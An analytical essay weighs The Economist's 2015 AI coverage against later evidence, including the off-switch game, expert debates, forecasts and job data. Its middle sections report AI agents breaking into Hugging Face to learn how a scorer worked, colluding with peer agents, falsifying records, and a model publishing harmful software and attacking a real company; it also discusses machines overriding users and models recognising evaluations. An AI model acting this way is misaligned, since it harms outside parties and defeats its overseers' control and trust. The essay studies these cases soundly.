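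The first term is the good lost if the machine switches itself off, and the second is the harm risked if it acts at once. Here they are 5 and 10, so the advantage is the smaller, 5. The advantage stays above zero as long as the machine assigns some probability to both outcomes, even if one is much more likely. With a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −20, for example, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9.

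The result depends on strong assumptions. The machine must aim at what is good for the user and take into account its uncertainty about what that is. The user must understand the plan well enough to judge it, and must choose rationally. Waiting for the user's answer must have no drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss what happens when the user makes mistakes. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school should not give the child an off-switch.

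But a confident machine may treat an adult like the toddler. If the user in the 90% example makes the wrong decision one time in five, deferring is worth only 6.8, and the machine does better by ignoring the user and acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of belief and human error, and describes the patterns assumed in the original paper as typically unrealistic.

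The leader was still right that an off-switch is worth having. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the ability to turn a system off one of the primary tools for reducing the risk. But their paper came out eighteen months after the leader and still offered only a simple model of one person and one robot. In 2015 nobody knew how to build a capable machine that would reliably leave its off-switch alone, so the leader was recommending a research project as though it were an existing safety device.

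### Planning or ignoring

The Economist gave two different pieces of advice in the same issue. The leader called it "prudent for societies to plan" for full AI, even if it was distant. The briefing ended by advising readers, for now, to "ignore the threat of computers taking over the world" and check that computers were not about to take their jobs. The two are partly compatible, since a government may need to plan for something that an office worker can safely ignore. But the briefing did not make this distinction, and someone who read only the briefing would not have learned that anyone needed to do anything about the threat.

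The leader's advice was better supported. If a problem is far off, that is a reason to spend less on it, but someone still has to work on it if the solution may take decades. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a blog post that admired the briefing, agreed that people were excessively scared. In a footnote, though, the blogger added that he was crossing his fingers that this put him on the right side of history.

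### The case for reassurance in 2026

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has an argument that does not depend on machines being weak, so it does not become outdated just because computers have improved since 2015. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, written after Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

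He mainly argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also rejects the assumption that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode with him, opens with that question.

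In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his case needs only the everyday sense in which one system is more intelligent than another. Studies of rats, primates and birds find that mental abilities tend to go together, so that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, and he argued that the same holds across generations of AI models. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence has no general scale, but a weaker one to Pinker's strongest point, the one about experiment. A machine that has to wait for laboratory results cannot improve its knowledge as fast as it can think, which counts against the fastest of Bostrom's scenarios. That limit doesn't make the machine safe, because it could be far from all-knowing and still outwit people. Russell's coffee robot is an example of a machine that could be dangerous without any drive to dominate.

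Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published that November, began his discussion of the forecasts with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one version, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker is right to be suspicious of such numbers, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them. But this also makes it hard to defend a number close to zero.

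The science writer Philip Ball published *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball thinks that arguing over probabilities misses the point, because the AI industry has imposed the whole story. He says the companies encourage a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, present technical progress as a law of nature, and benefit when journalists assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

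Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered critics who see the warnings as a commercial scheme. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also noted that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies.

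The events of 2015 support him. Hawking, Rees and Bostrom had no AI to sell, while Ng, who was building it for Baidu, told people not to worry. The Economist was reassured in 2015 because insiders were calm, and Ball is doubtful now because they are alarmed, but neither reaction settles whether the danger is real. Ball's criticism of the press is more persuasive. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow" and did not ask him how anyone had arrived at the figure.

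## What later evidence shows on the disputed points

In 2015 the dispute over machines without awareness rested on thought experiments. By late 2026 there were detailed records of real damage done by AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

### Harm without awareness or malice

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

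OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible because of a flaw in the test, but they still tried to get a passing score. They expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed.

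The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the common effort and, in METR's reading, because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This explanation holds whether or not they were conscious or bore Hugging Face any ill will.

One finding fits less well with Bostrom's argument that a machine would try to stay in operation. Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Many had little to lose, because their time was nearly up or they thought they had already spoiled their score. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer.

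The evidence on concealment is mixed. Martin said in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, that the agents hid their misbehaviour. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, about 7%, but all of them were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since they were trying to fool the scorer. That is only partly reassuring, because a record altered to fool the scorer will also mislead people who read it.

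In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents. In each, a single model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. In the worst case, the model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that this was part of the exercise.

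Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It changed its mind after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and giving the model clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and called the behaviour reckless. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

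Anthropic was judging its own product, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. A faulty set-up can't explain everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

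These cases undermine the briefing's main reason for calm, since a system can do serious harm with no goal except the one it was given. It is still unknown how far such a system would go. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent researchers to investigate such motives and their origins after every serious incident. There would be much less reason to worry if they could identify the cause in training and if removing it also stopped the behaviour in new situations.

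### Demand for autonomy

In its leader, The Economist saw little business case for machines with "interests and autonomy". Companies have since found a large market for autonomy. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 8th, 2026) announced a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

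Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day, according to a Ukrainian news story, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Many users connect it to their email and calendars and buy things through it. OpenAI sells a rival service called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request.

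None of these customers asked for a machine with interests of its own, so the leader was right about half of its claim. But the two halves are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI called the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Customers want an agent to be persistent when it has to book a difficult journey, but the same persistence makes an agent keep going when it should give up.

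The interests of the company that runs the agent also matter. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a share of what they spend through it. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. An agent that earns its maker a commission might steer its user towards one shop over another, even if it has no desires of its own.

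Sales figures cannot show whether the market will reward dangerous agents. A better test would be whether customers keep using an agent that stops at a limit and reports failure when a competitor's agent gets around the limit.

### Oversight and off-switches

The Hugging Face attack also tested the leader's one specific safeguard. OpenAI could stop its agents and had recently done so. After their activity caused an outage in an internal system on July 4th, OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the system and approved a restart on July 7th. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

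Most of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment early on July 12th, probably because an outside process ended their runs, though METR could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13th. Some of those that lost access decided to wait. The switch worked on these agents, but someone had to know when to use it. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

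It is harder to say whether a more capable system would leave its switch alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they would pursue something their developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

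Jurkovic and colleagues thought the "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The briefing had also relied on the weakness of existing machines. That was a good reason to feel safe in 2015, and to a lesser extent in July 2026, but it gets weaker as models improve.

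The leader's other safeguard, outside scrutiny, now exists, though largely on the companies' terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

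Microsoft has gone furthest towards making the off-switch a rule that models themselves must follow. In September 2026 THE Journal, a publication on technology in education, reported on Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is close to what The Economist wanted in its leader, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Writing such a rule is also easier than getting models to follow it, since Anthropic's models attacked strangers even though the company did not want them to.

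The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. American federal policy was much less settled. In June 2026 the government put export controls on an Anthropic model and lifted them within weeks. In July, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* complained that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along.

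After the summer's incidents, METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Martin writes that companies are unlikely to restrain themselves without a law, because each fears that a competitor will take advantage if it slows down alone.

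The best evidence on off-switches would come from outsiders testing a model that could avoid shutdown and believed nobody was watching. Such a test is hard to arrange. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

### How far away general AI is

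The leader called full AI "a very long way off". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 2014) had already reported a survey of 170 people, many of them AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only about a third of those invited replied, and people who expect AI soon may have been more likely to answer. Still, 2040 was 25 years away, which is not very long for a society to work out new institutions.

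Two forecasts from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a poll of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. DeepMind's Shane Legg gave his own estimate in November for what he calls "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Much of the difference comes from what each was forecasting:

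| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (2014) | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |
| Legg (2026) | AI can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |

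Experts have therefore not necessarily moved the date back by ten years since 2014. The institute's standard is much higher, because a single occupation that machines can't do is enough to delay it. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the incidents of the summer. Legg's standard is the lowest of the three, and he works for a company that is trying to meet it. His forecast will be the first that can be checked, at the end of 2027, if people can agree by then on what counts.

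Bostrom's argument depends less on the date than on the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests were no longer very useful because the models had reached the top of the scale.

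None of this establishes that a rapid rise in intelligence has begun, since research may get harder as fast as the researchers get better. Regular public measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies would help show whether one has, and these are largely the figures Anthropic redacted. But "a very long way off" is no longer a safe description. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, as AI approached the point where it might improve itself without human oversight.

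### Jobs first

The briefing advised readers to worry about their jobs before they worried about a takeover. The best-known estimate of the risk to jobs at the time was Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over, trained a program on the answers and official descriptions of each job, and used it to score 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

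Frey and Osborne estimated what automation would become technically possible, leaving aside wages, regulation and the new work that automation creates. People often read their estimate as a prediction that nearly half of all workers would lose their jobs, but an occupation can also survive when computers take over many of its tasks.

Economists have measured narrower effects. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records from the years after ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This is consistent with AI replacing the routine tasks that firms give to beginners, but other changes in hiring over the same years make the cause hard to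 isolate.

Translators are a useful case because they have competed with free software for longer than most workers. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) found that translators' employment grew more slowly in American local labour markets where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that America would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is a serious loss for a small profession, though most of it came from jobs that were never created rather than from dismissals.

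By late 2026, there was no sign that computers had replaced workers on a mass scale in the American economy as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. If computers had taken over close to half of the work, the figure would presumably be far higher. The main open questions are whether the job losses among young workers will spread to experienced ones, and whether the people affected will find other work at similar pay.

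The Economist was right to hedge its briefing with "at least, not yet" and "for now". An office worker who ignored the threat of a takeover in 2015 lost nothing by it. But the briefing gave readers no way to tell when "for now" had ended. The Economist also assumed that AI would threaten jobs before it escaped human control. In 2026 agents were escaping their developers' control while the evidence on jobs was still ambiguous.

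### How The Economist's own view moved

The Economist kept to its reassuring line for some time. In June 2016 its special report on AI included an article called "Frankenstein's paperclips". According to its subtitle, people in the technology business did not believe that AI would run out of control, but there were other ethical worries. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the magazine put AI on the cover again under the words "How to worry wisely", a phrase from the 2015 leader.

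The Economist's tone was quite different by April 2026, when it ran a leader called "The Mythos moment". Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI’s Dangerous Power* (2026) quotes The Economist's judgement that a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". The Economist emphasised what people might do with such a model, including attacks on banks and hospitals, rather than what the model might do by itself.

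In July, about a week before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, The Economist wrote that AI "has not yet caused a calamity, but it might". It called for a formal evaluation period before each release, followed by a gradual release starting with trusted institutions. Industry bodies would do the technical work under government supervision, as they do in finance and electric power. These proposals supplied some of the detail missing from the 2015 leader. The article also opposed holding powerful models back for long, arguing that societies adapt better to gradual improvements than to a sudden jump.

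By September 2026 The Economist was discussing loss of control directly. The page for its podcast episode *The end of the world is AI?* lists human extinction among the topics and asks whether AI is becoming "uncontrollably powerful". The article behind the episode was *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be* (2026), which the Hindustan Times reprinted. Its subtitle said that making AI safer was technically feasible but that American labs were at odds with their own government, and America with China. In its 2015 leader, The Economist had said that planning for full AI was "easier than it seems".
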